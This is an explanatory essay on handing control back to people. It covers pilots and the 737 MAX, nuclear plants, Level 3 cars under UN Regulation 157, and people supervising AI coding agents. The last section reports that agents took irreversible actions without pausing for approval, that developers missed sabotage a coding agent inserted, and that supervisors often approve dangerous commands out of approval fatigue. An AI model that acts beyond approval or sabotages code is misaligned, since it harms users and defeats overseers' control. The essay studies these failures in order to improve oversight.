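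In a moving simulator, airline pilots followed the stall recovery procedure less well when the stall surprised them than when they expected it (Landman, Groen and colleagues, 2017). One pilot said afterwards that he had had a different "mental image" of the task ahead and had to change it quickly (PsyPost, 2018). Annemarie Landman, who led the research, calls skills "brittle" if they work only in scripted scenarios.

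Startle and surprise often occur together, but they are different problems. Startle is a quick bodily reaction to something sudden, such as a loud noise. Surprise is a mismatch between what a person expected and what is happening, and it can last much longer. *Training Pilots for Unexpected Events* (Landman, van Oorschot and colleagues, 2018) explains surprise in terms of "frames", the mental structures people use to direct attention and interpret what they notice. A surprised pilot has to replace the frame, and until then may look in the wrong places or explain away a correct warning.

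After a handback, a driver who was using a phone usually knows almost nothing about the surrounding traffic and has to work it out, whereas a pilot may have a detailed but wrong understanding of the situation. Correcting this could well take longer, because the pilot's mistaken beliefs are reasons to doubt new information. Many of the other crews in the BEA's files thought the stall warning made no sense in cruise.

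Landman's group then tested whether less predictable training would help. They told one set of pilots in advance which control problems they would face and left the other set to work the problems out as they arose, according to Inside Science. In a later test that included a surprise, the second set used the throttle and their airspeed more effectively (PsyPost, 2018).

*Using Unpredictability and Variety in Pilot Training to Improve Performance*, a Delft University of Technology thesis that appears to describe the same experiment, reports that 21 airline pilots trained in two groups, each with only half an hour of flight time. A benefit from so little training is encouraging, but its size is uncertain with about ten pilots in a group. The result also doesn't show whether the benefit would last the months or years before a real emergency. Pilots in a simulator know that something is likely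 to go wrong, so even the surprise test was probably less surprising than a failure on a quiet night flight.

### The response that Boeing assumed

The safety of many systems depends on how pilots respond, so designers have to make assumptions about it. Wrong assumptions contributed to two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, a Lion Air flight in October 2018 that killed 189 people and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019 that killed 157.

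Both crashes involved the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). When a sensor measured too high an angle of attack, this software pushed the nose down by moving the stabiliser, the horizontal surface at the tail. A false reading from one of the aircraft's two sensors was enough to trigger it. The pilots were already flying by hand, so this was not a handback in the usual sense. They had to notice that an automatic system was counteracting their inputs and switch it off.

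The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process*, from September 2019, reports that Boeing assumed pilots would readily recognise the unwanted movement and counter it with the normal controls, without exceptional skill or strength. Boeing also assumed that they would take "immediate action" to relieve the heavy forces on the control column and, if the movement continued, follow the memorised procedure for a runaway stabiliser, which includes flipping two cutout switches. These assumptions were consistent with guidance from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator.

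Boeing decided pilots could make the "immediate" response in four seconds or less, according to Aviation Week's *Boeing Aware Of Pilot-Response Issues During MAX Certification, Report Finds*. This was one reason it classed the failure as "major", which ranks below "hazardous" and "catastrophic". The class determines how thoroughly a manufacturer has to guard against a failure, so an optimistic response time can lead to a weaker design.

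As early as 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to diagnose and respond to the failure in a simulator and found the outcome "catastrophic", according to CBS News. Six internal Boeing documents recorded the episode, which has its own section in the House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report*, but the company did not tell the FAA. One slow response doesn't establish how long a typical pilot needs, but it is strong evidence against assuming that every airline pilot will respond in four seconds, since a test pilot should be better at this than most.

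Boeing's tests for the safety assessment also simulated the stabiliser's movement without the faulty sensor reading that caused it. On the accident flights, that reading also made the captain's control column shake, which warns of a stall, and triggered alerts that the captain's and first officer's airspeed and altitude displays disagreed. The pilots had to interpret several problems at once, each with its own procedure. The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how these alerts might affect the pilots' response.

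### What the 737 MAX crews did

The flight data show why a single response time describes these accidents poorly. On the Lion Air flight, MCAS first pushed the nose down for ten seconds, and the crew countered it with the trim switches on the control wheel. About five seconds after they stopped, it pushed again. Later in the flight, it did so more than 20 times in six minutes. The crew countered it every time, although not fully at the end, but never disabled the system.

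A different crew had faced the same faulty reading on the aircraft's previous flight. After several nose-down movements, they noticed that the aircraft was trimming itself, and the captain used the cutout switches. He switched the system back on, saw the problem return almost at once and cut it off again. He probably learned more from this brief test than from any of the alerts. The crew then flew to their destination, trimming by hand.

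The Ethiopian captain started to counter the first nose-down movement about 12 seconds after it began. The crew then discussed the cutout switches and apparently used them, but by then the aircraft was badly out of trim, and they had to keep pulling on the column to stay level. Near the end, the data suggest that the switches were no longer in the cutout position. MCAS pushed the nose down once more, and the aircraft dived. The crew lost control despite identifying the right procedure, which shows that a correct diagnosis can come too late.

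Even if nearly all crews can respond in time, a failure that happens often enough can still cause many accidents. After the Lion Air crash, the FAA concluded that 99 of 100 crews could react successfully within ten seconds, yet it projected up to 15 more fatal accidents over the 737 Max's service life if nobody fixed the problem, according to AIN's *FAA Projected MCAS Could Cause 15 More Max Crashes* (2019). For example, if a failure happened on 1,500 flights and one crew in 100 couldn't cope with it, 15 aircraft would crash.

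Boeing has since changed MCAS to compare both sensors and push the nose down only once for each event, and pilots can overcome it by pulling on the column. These changes reduce the need for a fast diagnosis, and that is more dependable than asking pilots to diagnose faster. The NTSB also made seven recommendations to the FAA. It wanted manufacturers to consider every alert a failure might trigger, regulators to develop better ways to test assumptions about pilots, and cockpits to show which action matters most when several alarms sound together.

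The industry was still working through such proposals when a group of cockpit specialists reviewed them in GAMA's *Boeing 737 MAX Related Reports & Recommendations* (2023). The NTSB had noted that a joint study by the FAA and industry had already found existing methods for assessing human error unsatisfactory in 2002.

### Thirty minutes in a nuclear plant

Nuclear engineers assume nearly the opposite. If a serious fault develops in a reactor, automatic systems insert the control rods and start emergency cooling, and the operators' first job is to check that this has happened. The designer has to show that the plant will stay safe for a set period even if the operators do nothing.

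In its Safety Assessment Principles, Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation expects automatic systems to deal with any fault that develops in less than about 30 minutes. In the United States, the standard ANSI/ANS-58.8 sets minimum delays before a safety analysis can include an operator's action. These delays are measured in minutes and depend on the type of accident and how much the operators have to do.

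Boeing's four seconds was an estimate of how fast a pilot would respond, whereas the British thirty minutes is a deliberately cautious allowance, set so that the plant's safety doesn't depend on operators being quick. Reactor operators can often act within a minute or two, and the rule doesn't imply that they need half an hour to understand an alarm.

It also doesn't stop them from acting early and making a mistake. At Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, emergency cooling pumps started automatically about two minutes into the accident. Within a few more minutes, the operators had cut the flow sharply because a misleading water level made them think the system was too full. More than 100 alarms had sounded by then. Part of the reactor core melted. As on Air France 447, the automatic system had made the situation fairly safe or was doing so, and people's early actions made it worse.

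### Easier or harder than in a car?

Pilots usually have more time than drivers. Even in a full stall, Air France 447 took almost three minutes to fall from about 35,000 feet, while the Stanford drivers who failed had two seconds before they reached a closed lane. Pilots have less time near the ground, and both 737 MAX emergencies began shortly after take-off. Pilots also have procedures and regular simulator sessions, whereas most drivers have never practised a takeover.

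A second person can notice what the first has missed. The other Air France copilot saw that the aircraft was climbing and told his colleague several times to descend. The BEA thought his instructions were imprecise but good enough for the moment, and the nose did come down for a while. He then went back to diagnosing the failure.

The cockpit made it hard for him to see that the correction had been too small. Each pilot on an A330 has a separate sidestick, and neither can easily see the other's inputs. Roles were also unclear, because the captain had only implicitly left the less experienced copilot in charge. When the other copilot briefly took control, neither said clearly who was flying. A second person therefore helps most when both people know who is doing what and can see each other's actions.

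In other respects, a driver has the easier job. A driver who looks up from a phone sees the road directly, and a lorry's brake lights mean the same thing whatever has gone wrong with the car. Pilots flying in cloud at night know their speed and attitude mainly from instruments, which may have failed too. Reactor operators cannot see the core, which keeps producing heat after they shut it down. Drivers can often slow down and stop if they are confused, whereas pilots have to keep flying while they work out what is wrong.

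## How much time should a system allow, and what should it do meanwhile?

The United Nations rule for Level 3 motorway systems gives drivers at least ten seconds after a takeover request before the car begins stopping by itself. Nearly everyone who is awake can take the wheel in that time, but many will not yet know what the traffic is doing. How much this matters depends largely on what the car does during those ten seconds and afterwards.

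### What the United Nations rule requires

The ten seconds come from *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), which covers automated lane keeping systems. It allows these systems to drive a car at up to 130 km/h on roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and physically separate the two directions of traffic. The original version, which took effect in January 2021, had a limit of 60 km/h. United Nations treaty records list 57 parties to the regulation.

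For a planned event, such as a motorway exit, the car must issue the request early enough to stop before the event if the driver doesn't respond. For an unplanned event, it must issue the request as soon as it detects the problem. The regulation's examples of unplanned events include bad weather, missing lane markings, a load falling from a lorry and roadworks like those in the Department for Transport's experiment.

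After the request, the car keeps driving and is allowed to slow down, but normally not to stop. It has to switch off any film or game on its built-in displays at once and make the request more insistent within four seconds. If the driver still hasn't responded, the car begins the minimal risk manoeuvre, no sooner than ten seconds after the request. It turns on the hazard lights and brakes to a standstill, normally at no more than 4 metres per second squared. The driver can still take over while the car is braking. If a severe failure occurs, the car is allowed to start the manoeuvre immediately.

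At 130 km/h, a car travels 361 metres in ten seconds. Braking to a stop at 4 metres per second squared then takes another nine seconds and 163 metres. So a car that holds its speed until the manoeuvre begins has to issue the request at least 524 metres before a planned event.

The ten seconds in the UN rule differ from the time budget in most simulator experiments, where a driver who does nothing hits something when the time runs out. Under the rule, the car must keep dealing with hazards during the wait, using emergency braking if necessary, and then stop if the driver still hasn't responded. A slow response therefore leads first to a stationary car, which is less dangerous than an immediate collision but still dangerous.

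The car also has to check that the driver is available. It must have detected at least two signs of this in the last 30 seconds, such as blinking, a deliberate head movement or use of the controls. Otherwise it gives a warning, and after 15 seconds of warning it must issue a takeover request. A driver who falls asleep just after giving both signs could therefore sleep for 45 seconds before the request, and for 55 before the car begins to stop. At 130 km/h, the car would drive itself nearly two kilometres in those 55 seconds. Even when the driver is awake, blinking and head movements are poor evidence that they are aware of the surrounding traffic.

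### Why ten seconds?

The clause that sets the time at ten seconds includes no reason for that number. A more general clause requires enough time for a safe transition but doesn't specify how long that is.

Ten seconds fits the research available when governments agreed the rule in June 2020. In a 2015 experiment by Melcher and colleagues, which Liang and colleagues include in their review, drivers had ten seconds to take over at 100 km/h. They took between 1.4 and 6.7 seconds, with a median of 3.5, and the researchers recommended allowing ten. Gold and colleagues had earlier recommended at least seven seconds, although their drivers' situation awareness was still poor with seven. It is unclear whether the negotiators relied on these experiments, and ten is also a round number, which makes it easy to agree on.

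The ten-second rule is easier to defend as time to take the controls than as time to recover fully. Drivers needed eight seconds to detect hidden hazards normally, but people in the video-clip experiment were still getting better at judging other cars' speeds after 12 seconds.

### Why the average is the wrong basis

Drivers typically take back control in about three seconds, but the safety margin in a ten-second allowance depends on the slowest drivers.

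Suppose takeover times follow a log-normal curve with a mean of 3 seconds and a standard deviation of 1.5. These are round numbers chosen for illustration. In a log-normal curve, the logarithms of the times follow the familiar bell curve, whose mean μ and standard deviation σ come from

σ² = ln(1 + (1.5/3)²) = 0.223, so σ = 0.472

μ = ln(3) − σ²/2 = 0.987

Ninety-nine percent of handovers take at most e^(μ + 2.326σ), or about 8 seconds. For 99.9%, the multiplier of σ is 3.09 instead of 2.326, and the limit is about 11.5 seconds.

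| Time allowed | Handovers that take longer |
|---|---|
| 3 s | 2 in 5 |
| 5 s | 1 in 11 |
| 7 s | 1 in 47 |
| 10 s | 1 in 370 |
| 15 s | 1 in 7,400 |

About once every nine months, a commuter with two handbacks each working day would take more than ten seconds to regain control. Among 100,000 such commuters, about 540 cars would begin to stop every working day.

The 1 in 370 figure is an illustration of a skewed tail, not a measured rate, and it depends heavily on the assumptions. If takeover times followed a normal distribution with the same mean and standard deviation, only about 1 in 650,000 would exceed ten seconds. If they followed a log-normal distribution with the same mean but a standard deviation of 2 seconds, 1 in 90 would. An experiment with a few dozen people can estimate the mean fairly well but still leave a designer unable to choose between these figures.

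Real drivers may do better than the example because the request becomes more insistent, or worse because they know the car will wait. The curve also can't predict how often a driver will be asleep or ill. These cases probably account for most of the very long delays, and extending the wait from ten seconds to fifteen would barely help with them.

### Can a request come too early?

Liang and colleagues argue that any fixed time budget will be too short for some drivers and needlessly long for others. They propose that the car should predict how long this driver will take in this situation, then add a buffer:

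time budget = predicted takeover time + takeover buffer

The buffer gives the driver time to change lanes or slow down after taking control, and allows for errors in the prediction. A driver holding a tablet in heavy traffic would get an earlier request than one watching an empty road.

Liang and colleagues conclude from their review that takeovers go better as the time budget rises above what the driver needs, then worse if it becomes needlessly long. They describe this relationship as qualitative, so it doesn't specify how many seconds are best.

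The evidence that more time helps is much stronger than the evidence that too much time hurts. Liang and colleagues list the time budgets tested and recommended in 11 experiments. Six compared several budgets and recommended the longest, so they can't show that a longer one would have been worse. Two tested only one budget. The other three recommended less than the longest budget they tested, but one of these was the Stanford experiment, in which people drove no worse with eight seconds than with five.

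The review also cites findings that safety stops improving noticeably once the time budget is long enough, which suggests a curve that levels off. The argument that the curve then falls rests more on efficiency and on the risk that drivers will take an early request for a false alarm. Older drivers in one experiment preferred 45 seconds to 15. That doesn't show they performed better with 45, but it suggests that the point at which a request becomes annoyingly early also varies between people.

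The recommended budgets range from 5 to 15 seconds. Liang and colleagues calculate an average takeover time of 2.65 seconds and an average buffer of 6.00 seconds, excluding the Stanford experiment, which did not report takeover times. Without one experiment that recommended 15 seconds, the average buffer would be 5.3 seconds.

If a car needs the driver to avoid something, a budget of about 12 seconds is a more sensible starting point than the roughly nine seconds from adding the two averages, which repeats the mistake of designing for an average driver. The 12 seconds combines the 99th percentile in the log-normal example with a four-second buffer. Another experiment in the review compared buffers of three to six seconds and found that four was the shortest that kept collisions within the researchers' chosen limit. Both parts of the sum come from simplified conditions.

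Predicting how long a driver will need is the hard part of an adaptive time budget. Steering wheel and pedal sensors can detect whether a driver is physically ready, and Liang and colleagues rate the evidence for them as strong. In one place they describe eye tracking as ready for use, and in another as still emerging. Heart-rate sensors and similar devices are less proven. Even a prediction that is right on average could be badly wrong for the one driver in a hundred who most needs the time.

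For an unplanned event, the time budget depends on when the car's sensors detect the problem, so the car can't set it and can only make good use of the remaining distance.

### Slowing down and warning earlier

If a car at 130 km/h detects an obstacle 300 metres ahead and holds its speed, it will reach the obstacle in 8.3 seconds. If it brakes gently, at 2 metres per second squared, from the moment of the takeover request, it will take 13 seconds and arrive at about 37 km/h. The driver gains nearly five seconds, and the situation is less dangerous when that time runs out. The UN rule allows this braking. The drawback is that the traffic behind has to slow down too, for a reason other drivers may not be able to see.

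Slowing the car requires nothing from the driver, so I would expect it to be the most reliable remedy, except that its benefit depends on the gap behind the car.

The car can also warn in stages when it knows about an event in advance. A first notice two minutes before a motorway exit would let the driver finish a page and look around, and the takeover request could follow later. In a study by Pampel and colleagues, drivers controlled their speed better after 50 seconds' notice than after five, which supports giving early notice, though the study had only 16 participants. With up-to-date maps, the car could also know about many roadworks in advance.

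Some early notices will prove unnecessary because the roadworks have gone or the lane has reopened, and drivers may learn to ignore early notices in general. Drivers may also treat the first notice as permission to carry on with what they are doing until the second.

### Waiting until the driver is ready

A car could also keep control until it has evidence that the driver is ready, instead of handing over as soon as the driver touches the wheel. Having to say "Ready to drive" may be why more of the Loughborough drivers put their games down first.

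*The UN GTR for ADS*, an article by the vehicle security company AUTOCRYPT, explains that new United Nations rules separate automated driving features that need a person to take over from those that don't. A feature that needs a person must check that the person is ready before it transfers control. If nobody responds, the car must bring itself to a safe state.

Such a check could be easy to pass. In working papers summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle regulations, one test of readiness is whether the person has looked at an area relevant to driving. The drafting group accepted a proposal that counts the windscreen, side windows, mirrors and instrument display as such areas, and in some situations one glance at one of them is enough. Many of Pipkorn's drivers looked first at the instrument cluster, so they might have passed without looking at the road.

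A stricter check, however, could leave the car driving for longer in a situation it can't handle. It could also refuse control to an alert driver whose eyes the camera can't see because of sunglasses or glare. Regulation 157 limits these problems by letting the driver override the system at any time.

### Sharing the steering for a few seconds

Gradual transfer of control would replace the sudden change with a blend. In its simplest form, the car combines the two steering commands:

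steering applied = w × driver's command + (1 − w) × automation's command

The weight w rises from 0 to 1 over the handover. Suppose it rises evenly over five seconds, and after one second a startled driver jerks the wheel 20 degrees while the automation is steering straight ahead. w is then 0.2, so the car responds as if the driver had turned the wheel only four degrees.

This could soften the harsh swerves that Gold and colleagues saw. But the car would reduce the driver's steering just as much if the driver were avoiding a lorry that the automation had not detected. The system would need to distinguish a mistake from an emergency manoeuvre just when it has reached its limit.

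Blending also changes the effect of the same wheel movement from one second to the next. The drivers in Russell and colleagues' experiment had to adjust to even a single change that they knew about. The experiment shows why drivers might need help with steering after a handover, but it doesn't show that blending provides it. The case for gradual transfer is therefore weaker than the case for slowing down or warning earlier. Regulation 157 is mostly written for control that passes to the driver all at once. With limited exceptions, the system must switch off when a driver who is holding the wheel steers against it.

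### Fewer distractions and more practice

A car that follows Regulation 157 can switch off a film on its own screen but not a game on the driver's phone. A rule against handheld devices would probably shorten takeover times, since drivers respond more slowly when they have something to put down. Banning all activities except supervising the car would be harder to justify, because it would remove much of the reason to buy a Level 3 car and drivers with nothing else to do may become drowsy, as most did in Miller and colleagues' experiment.

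Practice might help more. If it cut the mean in the log-normal example from 3 seconds to 2 and reduced the spread in proportion, the share of handovers longer than ten seconds would fall from 1 in 370 to 1 in 7,400. Experiments found about that much improvement in the mean between a first and second takeover. The benefit might fade between requests. A car could schedule practice handovers on quiet roads, but each would be a real handover with some risk. Practice also doesn't help a driver who is asleep.

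### Where the car stops

Even with the other remedies, some drivers won't respond, and the car will have to stop. Regulation 157 requires it to choose the safest stopping place it can reach, but a system that can't change lanes during the manoeuvre may stop in its own lane. On a motorway lane that carries 1,000 vehicles an hour, 250 would approach the stationary car in 15 minutes, and each driver would have to notice it in time.

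The driver then faces an unusually difficult handback. The automation switches off at the end of the manoeuvre and can't be used again until the driver restarts the car, so someone who has just woken up in the middle lane has to pull away from a standstill into fast traffic.

Stopping on the hard shoulder is safer than stopping in a traffic lane, but some roads have no hard shoulder, and changing lanes to reach one has its own risks. Under Regulation 157, the car should not force an approaching vehicle to brake harder than 3.7 metres per second squared, so its sensors must be able to detect vehicles far enough behind it.

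China will require the extra capability. Its first mandatory standard for Level 3 and Level 4 systems, published in July 2026, applies to new types of vehicle from July 2027 and to all types a year later. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a Level 3 car whose driver doesn't respond must be able to change lanes and must aim to stop at the roadside without obstructing traffic. It may stop in its lane if a severe failure makes stopping at the roadside unsafe. SESEC's *China Issues First Mandatory Standard for L3/L4 Automated Driving System* adds that Level 3 systems must monitor whether the driver is ready to resume control. *China drafts new safety standards for autonomous driving systems* (2026), which discussed an earlier draft, noted that such requirements bring Level 3 closer to Level 4, where the car doesn't need a driver to take over within its operating conditions.

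### The law and the market in late 2026

The new United Nations rules do not yet replace Regulation 157. A UN forum adopted them in June 2026 with support from Canada, China, the European Union, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, and UN News expected them to take effect in about a month (*New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). But Regulation 185, the version that leads to mutually recognised vehicle approvals, can't take effect before the end of January 2027, because a notice of 30 July from the United Nations (2026) gives countries six months to object. If more than a fifth of them object, it won't take effect.

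A parallel version covers countries under a different agreement, including the United States. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that these countries should start the process of adopting it into national law, but can decline if they give a reason.

The new approach relies less on fixed tests with a pass mark. GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* reports that the approach puts more weight on monitoring after sale and on the manufacturer's own safety case, a structured argument that the vehicle is safe enough. This could suit handovers, because a manufacturer would have to defend its choices for its own car and drivers. It also makes the quality of the evidence crucial. To be 95% confident that no more than 1 handover in 370 takes longer than ten seconds, a manufacturer would need to record about 1,100 independent handovers with none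 over that limit.

The guidance may not require anything like this. The European Commission proposed removing references to user numbers and sample-size statistics from the guidance on testing the fallback response. It also proposed encouraging manufacturers to explain how many participants they chose, and to test people other than engineers. Further changes are likely. *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026), an online guide, reports that seven sponsors, including China, the European Union and the United States, asked in November for permission to prepare amendments, with final drafts due by January 2029.

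Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the transition period to be long enough for the user-in-charge to prepare to take control and then take it, but doesn't specify a number of seconds.

Few private buyers have had the chance to try a system covered by these rules. Honda leased 100 Level 3 cars in Japan from 2021, and Mercedes-Benz began selling its Drive Pilot system in Germany in 2022. Mercedes-Benz left Drive Pilot out of the revised S-Class it introduced in early 2026.

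Many carmakers instead offer more capable Level 2 systems, which give drivers no ten-second allowance to take over. The European Transport Safety Council objects to UN rules that allow these systems. In the council's *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules*, its automation specialist Frank Mütze calls it "a recipe for disaster" to expect someone to monitor a machine for long periods and then intervene in a split second.

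### Cars that never hand back

The most dependable way to avoid a bad handover is to build a car that can always reach a safe stopping place by itself, because the passenger's takeover time then no longer affects safety. The nuclear industry's thirty-minute allowance follows the same reasoning.

A car that never hands control back must either be limited to fewer uses or be much more capable. European Union approval rules for fully automated vehicles provide for services within a defined area, fixed routes between two points, and automated parking. A car that works almost everywhere, rather than only in such places, needs to handle the same roadworks and weather that currently trigger takeover requests.

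Such vehicles can still get stuck. Rules that Shanghai published in November 2026 require the operator of an immobilised driverless test vehicle to send someone to it within 15 minutes. The rules normally require one remote safety officer per vehicle, but allow one for up to three vehicles with approval. The person who takes over is then in a control room instead of the driver's seat, and may have been watching another car.

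## What do these limits mean for people who supervise AI agents?

A developer running three AI agents at once has much the same job as a Shanghai safety officer with three cars, except that the agents can usually wait. An AI agent is a program that uses an AI model to carry out a task in many steps, such as finding and fixing a software fault. It may work for minutes or hours before it prompts a person to approve something, correct it or take over. Studies from 2026 suggest that supervisors have more trouble judging the agents' work than responding in time.

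### How it differs from driving

A car at 68 mph travels 30 metres every second while its driver works out what to do, but a coding agent pauses until its supervisor answers. If the agent needs the time zone for a sales report, an example from *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026), a late answer only leaves it idle. Unless someone else is changing the same files, the work also stays as it was, so the supervisor's understanding of it does not go out of date in seconds, as a driver's understanding of traffic does.

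Some actions, such as sending an email or deleting a database that has no backup, can't be undone, so they leave no time to correct them. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) describes incidents in which people regained control only after the agent had begun or finished something consequential, either because it acted faster than anyone could react or because it did not pause for approval. This happened in 54 of the 60 incidents in one of the study's categories, but a collection of failures can't show how common the problem is in ordinary use.

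A driver can see most of what matters through the windscreen, but someone supervising an AI agent may have to read a long record. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Each user instruction led to an average of about ten actions and 2,400 words of output. *ParallelPilot* (Long, Shi and colleagues, 2026) cites an average adult reading speed of 238 words per minute. At that speed, the output from one instruction takes about ten minutes to read, and the output from a typical session of about four instructions takes about 40 minutes.

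The supervisor also has to find out how the agent went about the task. *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026) points out that older automated systems mostly carried out goals or instructions people had specified, while coding agents have more freedom to choose their methods. In Anthropic's sessions, people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of the decisions about how to do it.

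### How often do people approve without looking?

Claude Code originally asked for permission before it ran commands or changed files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says that this led to "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests. Most of the requests were probably safe, so the high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. If one request in 100 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would still approve 99% of all requests.

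The same article reports a more informative experiment. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 (13.6%) refused it. About 17% refused when the command came early in the session, and about 5% when it came after they had answered 50 or more requests.

The testers were not working on their own code, so they had less to lose than a developer at work, but they knew someone was evaluating them, which may have made them more careful. Anthropic also had a product to promote, an automatic check that blocked 89% of the same commands and became the default for many users in August 2026. Even if people were three times as careful with their own files, they would still approve most of the dangerous commands.

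People change how they supervise as they gain experience. An earlier Anthropic study, *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy in Practice*, found that new users let the agent do everything without asking in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to let the agent run, then step in when something looks wrong. According to Darwin AI's *How much freedom do we give AI agents?*, 32% of interruptions were to supply missing technical context and 17% were because the agent was slow or stuck. These figures don't measure how often people should have interrupted but didn't.

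The Decoder also reports that people had some involvement in 87% of the agent's actions on simple tasks but only 67% on complex ones. Complex tasks may need more supervision, but they also involve more actions, so approving every action takes more effort.

Approvals are only part of supervision. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), Dhanorkar and Passi interviewed 17 experienced developers, who also set limits beforehand, planned the work with the agent, watched it live and reviewed the results. Someone who approves every command may be relying on one of these other methods instead.

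### How well do people catch errors?

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete six short programming tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the automatic checks didn't catch. People fixed the defect in 28 of 71 cases. In the other 43, they usually didn't suspect it, and 34 times they rated their confidence at four or five out of five.

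In 65 of the 71 cases, these people tried to check the code beyond running the required checks, but often in ways that could not reveal the defect. In one task, the agent's code added up a customer's charges but ignored refunds. Running the supplied example again would not necessarily expose this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero.

In five cases, people ran a test that exposed the defect but did not realise what the result meant. In Endsley's levels of situation awareness, they reached perception but not comprehension.

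People spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks in which they recognised the defect and 5.8 minutes on those in which they missed it. Anyone who found a defect then had to fix it, so the difference doesn't show that another five minutes would have helped the others find it. People who resolved the defect spent 62% of their time not typing, compared with 43% for those who didn't. They may have been reading or thinking, in which case a system that judged supervisors' attention by keystrokes would wrongly rate them as less attentive.

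A visible failure made people more careful, but perhaps only briefly. They fixed 12 of the 24 silent defects that came immediately after a task in which the checks had failed. When a task with correct code came in between, they fixed 1 of 11. The drop fits the complacency that researchers have found with other reliable automation, but its size is very uncertain because only six people faced those 11 defects.

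Warnings don't always help either. Long and colleagues cite a study of more than 100 developers, 94% of whom failed to detect sabotage that a coding agent had inserted. Even when a monitor displayed explicit warnings, 56% accepted the malicious code.

Reviewing is also slow when someone else has set the task. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), 12 people judged answers that a web-browsing agent had already produced, half of which were wrong. With a standard record of the agent's steps, people took 233 seconds on average and judged 73% of the answers correctly. They had a soft limit of five minutes, so the time partly reflects that limit.

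A new display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions reduced the average time to 221 seconds and raised accuracy to 77%. But the paper's averages imply that the small gain in accuracy came entirely from people rejecting fewer correct answers. They caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either display. When they accepted a wrong answer, the new display made them more confident in it, at 4.8 out of seven instead of 3.6.

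### Nobody has timed the recovery

These experiments measured how long people spent on a whole task or review. Nobody appears to have measured how long a supervisor who has been doing something else needs to understand an agent's work as well as someone who followed it throughout. An experiment could compare the two groups after one minute, two minutes and so on, much as Samuel and colleagues compared drivers taking back control with people who had driven by hand all along.

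Resumption lag, the time before someone takes the first step in an interrupted task, doesn't show how long a supervisor needs to understand the situation, because they can click "approve" two seconds after returning without understanding anything.

Recovery seems to be hard for people who supervise AI agents. Of 16 developers whom Long and colleagues surveyed, 15 had difficulty reconstructing their agents' decisions and 14 found switching between sessions mentally taxing. In earlier interviews, one developer said that after concentrating on a second window, they couldn't remember, or even find, what they had told the agent in the first. A participant in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' research also found it hard to go back to a run that they hadn't checked immediately.

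The closest measurement is of agents taking over from other agents. In *Handoff Debt* (2026), some successors received only the files as the previous agent had left them, and had to rediscover what it had changed and tested. A full record of the earlier work reduced the median number of steps by 57 to 59%, and written notes by 20 to 46%. The effect on whether successors solved the task was smaller and less consistent. People might well benefit more from notes than from a full record, since they can't read the record nearly as fast as a model can.

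### How many agents can one person serve?

Research on robots offers a way to estimate what recovery time costs. In the early 2000s, the computer scientists Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich proposed a measure called fan-out, the number of robots that one person can keep busy:

fan-out = (time alone + time needing attention) / time needing attention

If an agent can work alone for 20 minutes and then needs 2.5 minutes of attention, the fan-out is 22.5 / 2.5, or 9 agents. While one agent has the person's attention, the other eight are working. But if the person first needs 1.5 minutes to recover the context, each agent takes four minutes of the person's time, and the fan-out falls by a third, to 24 / 4, or 6 agents. The 1.5 minutes is an assumption, because the measurements are missing.

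The formula also assumes that each agent needs help just as the person finishes with another, but real requests collide. In the example from *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, a second agent has a question at the same moment as the one with the sales report, and both have to wait for the same person. Questions whose answers are already in the project's files can also delay one that only the person can answer.

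Suppose one person supervises six agents. Each agent needs help at random moments, after 20 minutes of work on average, and each request takes the person four minutes on average. Under a standard queueing model, used for a mechanic who looks after several machines, requests wait nearly six minutes on average before the person gets to them. About four agents are working at any moment, compared with five if no agent had to wait for the person to become free.

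A more serious weakness is that fan-out rewards hasty reviews. With 20 minutes alone, an agent that needs 5.8 minutes of attention gives a fan-out of 4.4, and one that needs 10.8 minutes gives 2.9. Those are the average times from Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, and the higher fan-out belongs to the people who missed the defect. (The times include writing instructions as well as reviewing, so they are only a rough guide.)

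In practice, people usually run fewer than nine agents. Long and colleagues interviewed 14 experienced developers and found that they most commonly ran three sessions at once, although one had delegated small, separate problems to 20. An engineer in Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* usually has three or four open.

Long and colleagues also tested a tool that helped 16 developers plan parallel work and showed them which agents needed attention. At their busiest, the developers ran an average of 3.3 agents with the tool and 2.3 without it, and they completed 5.7 of six tasks instead of 4.2. They said they were much better at noticing when an agent had finished or needed them. They did not feel significantly more in control or more successful at redirecting an agent that had gone wrong.

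The tasks did not require anyone to review the code, so the experiment shows how many agents people can keep running, which may be more than they can check. The tool seems to have solved the easier half of the problem by directing people to where they were needed, as a good takeover request does for a driver. It did not make the work there easier to judge.

### What does Article 14 of the EU AI Act require?

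Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. High-risk uses include assessing people's creditworthiness and screening job applicants, so the requirement would cover an agent that ranked applicants but would not normally cover a coding agent.

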